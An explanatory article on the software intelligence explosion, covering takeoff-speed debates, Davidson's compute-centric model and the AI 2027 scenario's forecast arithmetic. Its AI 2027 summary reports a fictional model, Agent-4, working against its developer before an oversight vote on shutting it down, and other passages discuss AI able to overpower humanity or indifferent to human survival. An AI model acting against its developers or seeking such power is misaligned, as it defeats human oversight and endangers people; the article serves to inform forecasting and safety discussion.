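# Software intelligence explosion without a new AI paradigm: fast takeoff from automated research within deep learning

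## What is a software intelligence explosion?

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of very fast progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems do the research that improves AI software while the stock of computer chips stays roughly fixed. The improved systems would do this research faster or better, and the cycle would repeat. "Software" here covers the algorithms that train a model, the data the model learns from, the code around it and the techniques for using it. No such explosion has happened, and researchers disagree on whether one can. Governments and safety researchers care about it mainly because of its speed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that years of advances might fit into months or less.

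The underlying argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in which the mathematician I. J. Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Later writers usually date the argument to 1965, the copyright year of the volume it appeared in.

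Good's argument starts from a machine that already beats people at everything, so it does not cover the years before such a machine exists. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay from the online debate on AI safety, treats the original argument as a sufficient condition for very rapid growth and says most current disagreement is about what happens on the way there. Good's argument also covers any kind of improvement, whether from better algorithms, better chips or more chips, though these take very different lengths of time.

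### Why the software loop is quicker than the hardware loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes feedback loops by what the AI improves and estimates the delay in each.

| Feedback loop | What AI improves | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data, fine-tuning, ways of using a model | About three months to train a new leading model; much less for changes after training |
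| Chip technology | The quality of chips, through design and manufacturing research | Many months to bring new technology into factories and print a new stock of chips |
| Chip production | The number of chips, through AI and robots that build and run factories | Years to build new factories |

Suppose an AI system finds a better way to fine-tune a model, which means training it further after the main training run. Engineers can apply the method to an existing model and put the improved version to work on the next problem within days or weeks. An equally good idea for a chip takes longer to have an effect. Factories can start making a new design within weeks, but Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every twelve months, and Davidson and colleagues infer from this that factories would need about a year to make as many chips as already exist. Building more factories and data centres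 takes longer still.

The time that full training runs take weakens this comparison. If each cycle of the loop required a new three-month run, only about four cycles could happen a year. Companies can avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving one model after training, and more efficient methods would shorten the run needed to reach a given level of capability. Chan and colleagues list both workarounds but concede that it is unclear how much either can reduce the delay.

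The software loop would probably also start first. AI research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the data needed to automate them. In chip research, much of the expertise passes from master to apprentice at specialised firms, and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. Automating chip production would require advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly. Even if the software loop were too weak to cause an explosion alone, software and chips together could still cause a later, more gradual one.

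### How compute and software combine

Compute means computing power. An AI company uses training compute to produce finished models, experiment compute to test research ideas, and additional compute to run finished models for customers and its own staff. Software progress means getting more capability out of the same compute. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by software efficiency.

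A company might train a model with 100 units of compute. A year later, it has three times as many chips for training and can use 300 units. Its researchers have also found better algorithms and data, so each unit now achieves what three did before. The new model is trained with 300 units of physical compute but 900 units of effective compute, because the old methods would have needed 900 units to match it. The two threefold gains multiply to give a ninefold gain in effective compute.

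In this example, the two factors contribute the same number of doublings. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* is a mathematical model of the loop from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works. It also assumes an even split, with half of recent AI progress coming from more compute and half from better software.

If hardware stayed fixed and software kept improving at its old rate, effective compute would triple each year instead of growing ninefold, and progress would be half as fast. Software would have to improve twice as fast to make up for the missing hardware growth. According to Davidson and colleagues, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has recently produced an improvement about as large as the one between successive OpenAI language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In this example, an increase of that size takes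 a little over three years at ninefold yearly growth and more than six at threefold. In a software intelligence explosion, software alone would produce it in far less time, though any exact threshold for what counts as an "explosion" is fairly arbitrary.

Experiment compute influences how fast software efficiency grows, though it does not appear in the multiplication. In the Forethought model, software progress depends on cognitive labour, which designs better algorithms, and on compute for experiments, which tests them. Experiment compute stays constant, but cognitive labour rises in proportion to software efficiency, because after automation the researchers are software. If the software becomes ten times as efficient, the same chips supply ten times as much research labour, which then improves the software further. Whether this feedback speeds up or fades depends on how much software progress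 each doubling of research effort yields, and on how far extra cognitive labour can make up for experiments that the company lacks the chips to run.

### What it means to automate AI research

A researcher at an AI company might suspect that models learn faster when their training data come in a certain order. She designs an experiment, writes the code and trains two small models that differ only in the order of their data. She checks whether the difference in learning is real and whether it holds for a somewhat larger model, then argues for using the method in the next big training run. Her colleagues produce artificial training data, build environments where models learn by trial and error, and keep long runs from crashing. All of this work requires research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth the compute and interpreting their results correctly.

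This work can be partly or fully automated. If an AI system writes the code but a person still chooses the experiments, only one step speeds up, and the remaining steps limit the overall speed. Under full automation, AI systems do every step. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* defines full automation as AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That is 900 times as much thinking per researcher, so a staff of 1,000 would become the equivalent of 900,000. Progress would speed up by much less than 900 times if the experiments had to share the same chips as before.

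Workforces of this size are possible because training a model takes far more compute than running it. Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow* illustrates this with outside estimates for GPT-4. Training took about 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations over roughly four months, or 3 × 10¹⁸ a second. Producing one token, a fragment of a word, takes about 10¹² operations. The training chips could therefore produce about three million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 tasks in parallel at ten tokens a second each.

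This calculation estimates the number of copies, not how capable each one is. To convert copies into researchers, the essay defines expert-level AI as AI for which each token is worth a tenth of a second of an expert's thought. It does not claim that GPT-4 met this standard. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems met a similar standard and cost about as much to run as today's, one leading developer could now sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas the companies employ thousands.

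Recursive self-improvement, the general name for AI helping to build better AI, is a much broader category than a software intelligence explosion. *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, separates a weak form from a strong one. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as when Iron Age smiths used iron to make iron or railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, the technology plans and carries out the development of its successor autonomously, which no technology has yet done. The distinction helps readers avoid treating every AI-written line of code as the start of an explosion. It is less useful for predicting the speed of progress, since the essay allows that weak recursion, with people still setting the goals, could soon bring faster gains than any so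 far.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to. Any improvement loop needs a signal that separates better results from worse ones, and in an automated loop that signal replaces a human judgement. Programming readily provides such signals because a program passes or fails its tests, but choosing a question worth asking does not. Salvaggio expects that many copies of one model, left alone with tasks that a machine can grade, would converge on the same ideas. Chan and colleagues are more hopeful about AI research in particular, because an AI agent can quickly test whether a change speeds up progress. Much of their disagreement is about how much of a researcher's work a machine can check, which a benchmark made up of checkable tasks cannot measure.

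### Continuous, fast, and within one paradigm

Researchers use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. People debating takeoff often conflate the questions of whether progress is continuous, whether it is fast, and whether it stays within one paradigm.

*Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* describes continuous progress as roughly what past progress would lead one to expect, with no single project suddenly getting far ahead of all earlier ones. A fast takeoff takes little calendar time. Progress within one paradigm keeps the same basic recipe, which today is large neural networks trained by gradient descent with large amounts of data and compute. Gradient descent repeatedly makes small adjustments to a model to reduce its errors.

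A takeoff can be both continuous and fast. This is easy to miss because people long called continuous takeoffs "slow". Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* makes the point with Mount Everest, whose face is continuous, since no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but still very steep. Planned Obsolescence expects AI progress to continue its recent trend without a break, yet it also expects less than a year between AI that matches human experts at AI research and AI that could easily overpower humanity.

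Earlier technologies help explain what causes a real jump in progress. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* compares guns, aircraft and nuclear weapons. Early guns were worse than crossbows and improved through a long series of inventions. Their progress sped up greatly during the Industrial Revolution but stayed roughly continuous. Powered flight arrived abruptly, partly because few people were working on it and partly because there are few intermediate steps between gliding and flying. Nuclear weapons also came in a jump, because a fission chain reaction physically cannot occur until many separate breakthroughs are in place.

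AI looks more like guns, because it has enormous investment behind it and slightly worse systems are useful too. The counter-argument, which the essay traces to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that self-improvement resembles the chain reaction, because below some threshold each improvement leads to too few others and the process dies out, while above it the process runs away. The essay replies that AI able to speed up research a little should come before AI able to speed it up a lot, so the acceleration should be gradual. There could still be a threshold, but a feedback loop does not imply one, so the claim needs separate evidence.

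Gradual acceleration can even bring the end point sooner. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that in a smooth takeoff AI helps develop AI throughout, whereas in a sharp one nobody seriously applies it to that work until near the end.

Paradigms can change while the overall trend stays smooth, with each new recipe improving quickly and then levelling off as the next takes over. The word "paradigm" is used in different senses. Chan and colleagues count "novel paradigms" among software advances, citing DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's early work on models that learn to reason through trial and error. Those models are still large neural networks that learn by gradient descent, so if a paradigm is the basic recipe, they extend the old one.

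Any combination of the three properties is conceivable. Scaled-up versions of today's models could improve smoothly over decades or within a year, or one of them could cross a threshold and jump in capability with no change in method. A new method could start out worse than the old one and overtake it gradually, or it could outperform every existing system from the start. The contested question is whether larger versions of present AI systems, working on their own software, can produce a fast takeoff before anyone finds a fundamentally different way to build AI.

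## Why was steady scaling expected to mean a slow takeoff?

Scaling means training larger networks with more data and compute, using much the same recipe. People who expected AI to improve this way usually expected a slow takeoff, while those who expected a fast takeoff usually thought it would come from a discovery nobody had yet made. Few writers have explained the link between scaling and slow takeoff in full, but the reasoning is roughly as follows.

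1. AI capability rises smoothly as developers add compute, data and research effort.
2. These inputs grow at a steady rate.
3. Capability therefore keeps rising at about its recent pace, up to the human level and past it.
4. AI slightly below the human level comes first and already has large effects, so the world gets ample warning.
5. The passage from human-level AI to far more capable AI therefore takes many years, and only something that breaks the trend, such as a new paradigm, could shorten it.

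Hardly anyone defended the whole argument from steady scaling to slow takeoff. The online textbook of CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, comes close to the popular version. It links continuous takeoff to current trends in scaling and algorithms, and says this should leave more time for safety measures and regulation. But it also says that continuous growth may be exponential or faster.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and the best-known advocate of slow takeoff, argued that AI progress would be smooth and its effects would appear early, but he expected the pace to rise steeply. Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed that the effects would be smooth or the pace steady. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, expects a new paradigm to cause a fast takeoff. Tom Davidson kept the assumption that capability rises smoothly with inputs, and calculated what happens when growth in those inputs accelerates.

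### What "slow" meant

According to AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow in his book *Superintelligence* if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. Christiano defined a slow takeoff by economic growth instead. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", he predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year.

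World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. Christiano's "slow" takeoff therefore includes a period when the economy grows roughly seven times as fast as it does now, followed by much faster growth. A three-year transition from human-level to vastly superhuman AI would be moderate on Bostrom's scale and could still be slow on Christiano's.

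His post *Hyperbolic growth* shows how steep a curve he had in mind. He listed how long the world economy took to double each time since the year 0. The first doubling took about a thousand years, the next took 600, the one that ended in 1860 took 100, and the one that ended in 1975 took 15. Growth has slowed since then, but he expected it to accelerate again, without claiming to know when. He gave a possible sequence in which successive doublings take 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0.5 years. The last four of these multiply output sixteenfold in eight and a half years. Growth speeds up without a sudden jump, because each doubling takes between two-fifths and half as long as the one before.

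Christiano called this extrapolation speculative. A commenter on the post objected that annual growth had fallen by almost half over three doublings since 1965, so the period of fastest growth may already be over. The sequence is weak evidence about the future economy, but it shows that Christiano, the leading advocate of "slow" takeoff, never predicted a gentle one.

### The case for smooth progress

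Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a powerful technology is easier to build, so somebody builds it earlier, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would already change the world. In support, he reasoned that if a developer could raise some sum to train AI capable of taking over the world, somebody should have found it worthwhile six months earlier to spend half as much on AI that could transform the world but not take it over, because six months of enormous profits would have repaid the cost.

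That argument depends on a crowded and well-funded field, where few profitable ideas remain untried. Christiano said so when he and Yudkowsky debated the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He estimated that spending on AI research was roughly $10 billion a year at the time and guessed that it would reach something like trillions before takeoff. He said he would not have much confidence in his prediction if the world changed drastically before investment had grown that much. He also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay that retells the debate.

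History gives Christiano's view some support. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities) finds that large jumps in an ongoing trend are rare across technologies. It treats the moment when something first works separately, since any measure that starts at zero must leave zero at some point. Many of Yudkowsky's favourite examples, such as the first aeroplane to fly and the first nuclear chain reaction, belong to this separate category. Whether the historical record favours Christiano therefore depends partly on whether an AI that can improve itself is a better version of existing AI or the first working example of something else.

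### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky accepted that every technology has precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95 per cent of the ideas must have even 10 per cent of the impact. He pointed out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* illustrates the point with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Researchers publish a minor paper about progress on a benchmark in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

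He also doubted that the approach of powerful AI would show up in world output. Regulation can keep a working self-driving car off the road for years, and designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when approval and manufacturing take up most of the time. He expected economic growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until AI ended the world. This is a serious objection to Christiano's definition of takeoff, but it weakens his underlying claim less. An AI company needs no regulator's permission to use its own models for research, so research could speed up visibly inside companies while the wider economy barely changed. In the exchange, Christiano therefore turned from output to research speed, and asked when AI would make the whole field move twice as fast, after allowing for every real bottleneck.

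#### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued longest over human evolution. Chimpanzee and human brains share most of their design, yet only humans built cities and spacecraft. Humans and chimpanzees split from their common ancestor about seven million years ago, out of 500 million years of animal evolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* calculates that the same fraction of the history of AI since the 1950s is about one year. If AI research followed the same course, the step from chimpanzee-level to human-level AI would be too short for a four-year doubling of the economy.

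Christiano replied that natural selection did not select for skill at science or technology, so small changes could greatly improve animals' ability in those areas. Developers do optimize for usefulness, so they should pick up such gains as they go. The essay compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products for years without a sales department, then opens one and sees sales leap only because it had neglected something obvious.

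Yudkowsky conceded that deliberately pursuing general ability should change the shape of the curve somewhat. But he maintained that evolution had still revealed that, with intelligence, a small change to a design can extend its abilities to a huge range of new tasks. The essay sides more with Christiano here and gives the evolution analogy little weight. That seems right for forecasting dates, since one case of undirected evolution is too little evidence to establish the speed of a directed research programme. The analogy is still evidence against the view that a sudden gain in general ability is impossible.

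#### Mediocre self-improvers

Christiano expected AI that is "mediocre at self-improvement" to arrive before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered with a calculation about nuclear chain reactions. A reactor's multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. Factors of 0.999 and 1.001 are very close, but over 10,000 generations a million neutrons shrink to about 45 at the lower factor and grow to about 22 billion at the higher one. By the same logic, AI might go from mediocre to great at improving itself in a month or even an hour.

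Christiano replied that research differs from a reactor because human researchers are already producing progress, and AI adds to it. Suppose people contribute 100 units of progress every year, while AI contributes 10 in the first year and doubles its contribution each year after that. The yearly totals are 110, 120, 140, 180, 260 and 420. AI overtakes people in the fifth year, when it contributes 160 units to their 100, and the total grows faster each year without a sudden jump. Christiano saw no reason why AI would overtake human researchers only once it could double its ability in ten seconds, rather than as soon as it was about as fast as they were. He expected AI at that point to need something like a year, rather than weeks, to become twice as impactful.

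This answers the reactor analogy as long as people use weaker AI for research along the way. Christiano accepted this condition. He thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day became willing.

### A new paradigm as the source of speed

The classic story of a fast takeoff combined speed with several other expectations. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a typical version from one or two decades earlier. A small team with very little compute builds a system that improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, in an unprepared world. Without a prior technical breakthrough in safety, the system does not care at all whether people live or die.

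Byrnes still defends this kind of takeoff, and expects it to come from a different and much more powerful paradigm than today's language models. The later *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* again centered on "brain-like" AI as a qualitatively different next generation, even though the interviewer was impressed by how capable and well-behaved Anthropic's coding agent had become.

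One objection is that if such a paradigm existed, somebody would have found it already. Byrnes concedes that hugely profitable technologies rarely see sudden breakthroughs that people could have made many years earlier, but he offers a few exceptions, including the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and the wheeled suitcase. Neither attracted research spending on the scale of AI, so they are weak evidence about how often a crowded field overlooks a major breakthrough. A new paradigm might also mature gradually. Before anyone could use it to train a superintelligence on a single small machine, a company with a vast cluster could probably use a cruder version to automate much of its research.

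If Byrnes is right, a new paradigm is one route to a fast takeoff. The popular argument depends on the stronger claim that it is the only route, and the power of a new paradigm isn't evidence for that.

Advocates of slow takeoff also often expected several rival developers to reach powerful AI at about the same time, and expected AI that learned gradually from human data to acquire fairly human-like goals. These expectations are separate from the speed of takeoff, and either could prove right or wrong in a fast one.

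### The hidden premise of steady inputs

The second step in the popular argument, that inputs grow at a steady rate, usually went unstated. Companies take years to recruit and train researchers, investors increase budgets in stages, and chip factories expand at a limited pace. When all these inputs grow by similar percentages each year, AI progress follows a regular trend. That trend depends on both how much progress a given amount of input produces and how fast the input grows, but it is easy to mistake it for a property of the technology alone.

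Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, made this dependence central to the debate. He proposed that each side write down its assumed returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligent a system becomes by using its intelligence to improve itself. Each side could then name the historical observations that contradicted its rivals' assumptions.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected Moore's law, the doubling of transistor density on chips about every 18 months, to continue at the same pace even after the arrival of superintelligence. In a passage from the report quoted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*, Yudkowsky asked him to imagine chip designers who think a million times faster than people, and so get through a year of thought in 31 seconds. It would be strange if they still needed 18 months to produce the next generation of chips. Dividing 18 months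 by a million gives about 47 seconds, though the essay notes that other inputs would limit progress long before it became that fast.

The same reasoning applies to software, where new ideas can be used without building a factory. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes 1,000 researcher-years of work. A company with 1,000 human researchers needs 12 months per doubling, or 48 months for four. If AI systems equal to 1,000 researchers do the work instead, on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of researchers those chips can run. The first doubling still takes 12 months, but the next three take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, for a total of 22.5 months. Each doubling takes the same amount of research in both cases, and the AI systems finish sooner only because their research workforce grows as the software improves.

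Christiano sketched a very similar series in 2021. He suggested that once AI had doubled the speed of all AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three months. If the intervals kept halving, they would never add up to more than a year. The takeoff he described was therefore smooth but potentially very fast, and his argument didn't rely on a new paradigm. The popular inference from steady scaling to a slow takeoff includes the smoothness he described but leaves out the acceleration.

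Even though the premise is false, a fast takeoff might not happen, because the feedback could still fade for lack of ideas or of chips for experiments. But those reasons for doubt are different from the claim that a smooth past trend must continue at the same pace.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

In 2023, a report by Davidson for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy made an early attempt to replace the argument from trends with a calculation, deriving a takeoff of a few years from scaling alone. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He first estimated how much more effective compute the fully capable AI would need. The length of takeoff depends on how quickly developers close this gap, and they speed up as AI takes over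 parts of the research.

Astral Codex Ten summarises Davidson's central estimate as about three years from AI that can do 20 per cent of jobs to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Counted from roughly human-level AI, his takeoff would last about a year.

A simplified version of the calculation helps separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the starting gap. In a later talk, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson cited an estimate from the research group Epoch that the compute for training leading models was growing about fourfold a year. If software efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows twelvefold. If AI then makes software progress three times as fast, software efficiency grows 27-fold a year and effective compute 108-fold. The gaps below are hypothetical.

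| Gap in effective compute | Time at the steady rate | Time with software progress three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000-fold | 3.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 100-million-fold | 7.4 years | 3.9 years |

Steady scaling closes the smaller gap in under four years without any help from AI. Whether it implies a slow takeoff therefore depends heavily on how far apart the two levels of AI are, which nobody can measure directly. Feedback shortens the time in both rows, and would shorten it further if software progress kept accelerating instead of settling at three times its old speed.

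Davidson's model assumes that capability rises continuously with effective compute, so it cannot produce the sudden jump Yudkowsky expected. This is a weakness in light of Yudkowsky's objections, but it makes the model useful here, because Davidson assumed the smooth progress that gradualists expect, left out any new paradigm, and still arrived at a takeoff that most people would call fast. Later scenarios, including AI 2027, also rely on AI supplying the research labour.

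### Gradual automation and rival developers

The best remaining argument for a slow takeoff is that AI would automate research task by task, and the tasks people still did would limit the overall speed. If AI did half the work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, research would go only twice as fast. It would go five times as fast with 80 per cent of the work automated, and ten times as fast with 90 per cent. If the automated share rose from zero by ten percentage points a year, research would reach double speed after five years and ten times its old speed after nine. The speed-up would be spread over most of a decade, and people could use and study weaker systems throughout.

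The same arithmetic also implies that progress would speed up very sharply at the end of the process, since the last tenth of the work accounts for most of the delay. Christiano expected no great leap, because companies would arrange their work around whatever people still did. By the time people left the process, they would be adding only modestly to its output. Yudkowsky replied that this was a poor description of how cars replaced horses or how computers overtook people at Go. For AI research, whether there is a leap depends on whether the last human tasks are ones a company can do less of, such as writing reports, or ones that everything else waits for, such as deciding which experiments to trust.

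The expectation of a slow takeoff also rested on competition. When one company shows that a method works, rivals copy it, and governments and researchers can see roughly where the field stands. Copying limits how far any one company gets ahead, but it need not slow the field down, and may speed it up as each company builds on the others' results. Rivals can also copy only what they can see. Yudkowsky expected the decisive AI to be a research prototype far ahead of anything on sale. If so, rivals and governments might learn of each step only after the company had taken the next one.

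## How does AI 2027 reach superintelligence in a year, and does it need a new kind of AI?

Davidson's model estimates how long a takeoff would last but does not describe what an AI company would do during it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes this in a dated story. Between March and December 2027, a fictional company goes from AI that writes all its code to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, Eli Lifland is a forecaster, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material as a narrative. The group ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for these events, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

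AI 2027 supports its scenario with two forecasts, one of when AI will be able to do all the coding in AI research and one of how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. The claim of a one-year takeoff depends on the second forecast, but the most detailed public criticism concerns the first.

### From coding assistant to superhuman researcher

The company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. Its progress depends on the AI research progress multiplier, which is how many times faster software progress is with AI help than with humans alone. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take to run. In early 2026, OpenBrain's researchers use a model called Agent-1 and make a week and a half of ordinary progress each week, a multiplier of 1.5. Agent-1 solves well-specified coding problems very quickly but is bad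 at even simple long tasks, such as beating a video game it has not played before.

By January 2027, improved versions of Agent-1 can double the pace of software progress, and its successor Agent-2 can triple it. OpenBrain trains Agent-2 on synthetic data, on recordings of people solving long tasks, and by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. OpenBrain keeps training Agent-2, updating it every day with data that the previous day's version generated. Agent-2 is almost as good as the best people at designing and carrying out experiments, but its research taste only matches that of a scientist at the company's 25th percentile. Each human researcher now manages a team of AI copies.

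In March 2027, thousands of Agent-2 copies help find two new methods, which OpenBrain builds into Agent-3, the first superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. Software progress is still only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because coding is just one of the things that limit research. People still choose the experiments because research taste has proved hard to train. Research decisions take a long time to show results, and there is little data to learn from.

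OpenBrain then uses its automated coders to build training environments for the missing skills, where a thousand copies receive a few hundred chips and a research problem and are scored on how impressive their result is. The multiplier reaches 10 by June. Most of the company's staff can no longer contribute, although removing everyone would still slow research by half. The multiplier is 25 in August and 50 in September, when Agent-4 arrives. A single copy of Agent-4 working at human speed is better at AI research than any person, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, equivalent to 15 million outstanding researchers. They speed up software progress only 50-fold because they have too little compute for their experiments.

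The multiplier applies only to software. About half of earlier progress came from additional compute, which keeps growing at its normal rate in the story, so a tenfold multiplier makes overall progress only about five times as fast. OpenBrain responds by giving its existing model almost continuous reinforcement learning instead of starting new giant training runs, which would each take months.

A high multiplier also uses up the available improvements sooner. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a GPT-4-class model whose training cost halves every year under ordinary research. A multiplier of 100 would cut the halving time to 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten halvings would remain before progress ran into hard limits, so the burst would end after a few weeks.

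In November, Agent-4 produces Agent-5, which is twice as far above the best human researcher as that researcher is above a typical OpenBrain scientist. OpenBrain has superintelligence by December.

International rivalry affects this pace mainly in October, when evidence emerges that Agent-4 is working against the company. A Chinese competitor is two months behind, and an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In an alternative ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 has a multiplier of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4 by then. Safer-1's successor matches the October version of Agent-4 in January 2028, so the decision delays progress by about three months.

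### Turning decades of research into months

*Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), gives the reasoning behind the story's final nine months. They take as given that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and define four milestones.

A superhuman coder can do all the coding that AI research involves. The company can use 5 per cent of its compute to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has researchers, each completing tasks 30 times as fast as its best human coder. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all research work, including choosing experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher is better than the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and median researchers at the company, measured in doublings of skill. Artificial superintelligence is better than the best humans by a similar margin at every cognitive task.

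Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people would need to cross each gap without AI help. They then estimate the multiplier at the start and end of the gap and simulate how quickly the work would go as the multiplier rises. The table gives their medians, with 80 per cent ranges in brackets.

| Milestone | Forecast date | Date in the story | Human-only time to next milestone | Multiplier | Simulated time to next milestone |
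|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Mar 2027 (assumed) | Mar 2027 | 15% chance of none; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Jul 2027 (Mar 2027 to Mar 2028) | Aug 2027 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Nov 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | Nov 2027 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Apr 2028 (Jun 2027 to after 2100) | Dec 2027 | – | 2,000 | – |

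The forecast assumes no increase in training compute, and its estimates of how long humans alone would take also assume a fixed number of researchers. In the story, OpenBrain keeps adding chips, so the forecast leaves out one source of faster progress.

People alone would need four years to cross the first gap, from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher. At a constant multiplier of 5, this would take 9.6 months, and at a constant 25 it would take 1.9 months. The multiplier rises from 5 to 25 as the work proceeds, so the time needed lies between these figures. If it rises by a constant percentage with each equal portion of work, the four successive years of work go at roughly 6, 9, 14 and 20 times human speed. They take about 2.0, 1.3, 0.9 and 0.6 months, a total of just under five months. The simulation's median is shorter, at 0.3 years (3.6 months), partly because in 15 per cent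 of cases the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher and the gap disappears.

The same calculation has a general form. If H is the human-only time, and a and b are the multipliers at the start and end of the gap, then

calendar time = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the second gap, this is 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln 10, or 0.30 years. For the third, it is 95 × (1/250 − 1/2,000) / ln 8, or 0.16 years. Both match the simulated medians.

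AI 2027 fits 118 years of human research into less than a year. The third gap requires 24 times as much human work as the first but takes about half as long, so the forecast depends on the multiplier growing faster than the difficulty of the work. If the multiplier stopped rising at 25, the second gap would take nine months and the third nearly four years. Delays can be far longer than any possible time saving, so the median date for superintelligence is 13 months after the superhuman coder, although the three median gaps add up to only about nine months.

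### Where the estimates come from

No data exist on AI far better than human researchers, so Kokotajlo and Lifland base their numbers on judgement and small surveys. They derive the 19 years for the second gap from a rule of diminishing returns. They assume that by the time AI matches the company's median researcher, the field has accumulated 10 years' worth of research at its 2025 rate. People alone would then need about five more years to reach AI that matches the best researcher, which multiplies the accumulated research by 1.5. The next milestone is by definition two more steps of the same size, so the total must grow 1.5-fold twice more, from 15 years to nearly 34, a difference of about 19 years. If the five-year step took ten years instead, the second gap would need 60 years of human work.

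The estimate that a superhuman coder would make research 5 times as fast comes from multiplying several guesses. Code would get written about 100 times as fast, but experiments would still take time to run, and people would still have to plan and interpret them. Because the next experiment would be ready as soon as the last one ended, the company could give most of its chips to its most urgent project, which might speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Smaller experiments might contribute a factor of 1.2 to 2, fewer wasted runs another 1.2 to 2, and more elaborate experiments 1.1 to 1.5. Identical copies of the coder share blind spots, which might reduce the gain by up to a fifth. The combined estimate is 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lower to 5.

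For a superhuman researcher, the same method gave a multiplier of 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected as too high. They relied instead on two calculations from survey answers, which gave 26 and 24. The first assumes researchers who think 30 times as fast on the same chips, and so have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought. After adjusting the results of a small poll, they estimate that this shortage reduces the speed-up to 22 per cent of its full value, or about sevenfold. They then multiply by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best, and lower the result for lack of diversity. The second calculation starts with a survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies, who estimated how much faster AI would advance with 30 fast copies of each colleague.

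The agreement between 26 and 24 is weaker evidence than it looks because both calculations use the same factor of 2.5. That factor comes from eight acquaintances who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the poll about scarce compute had six respondents. Kokotajlo and Lifland call their survey data informal and the SC figure "just a guess".

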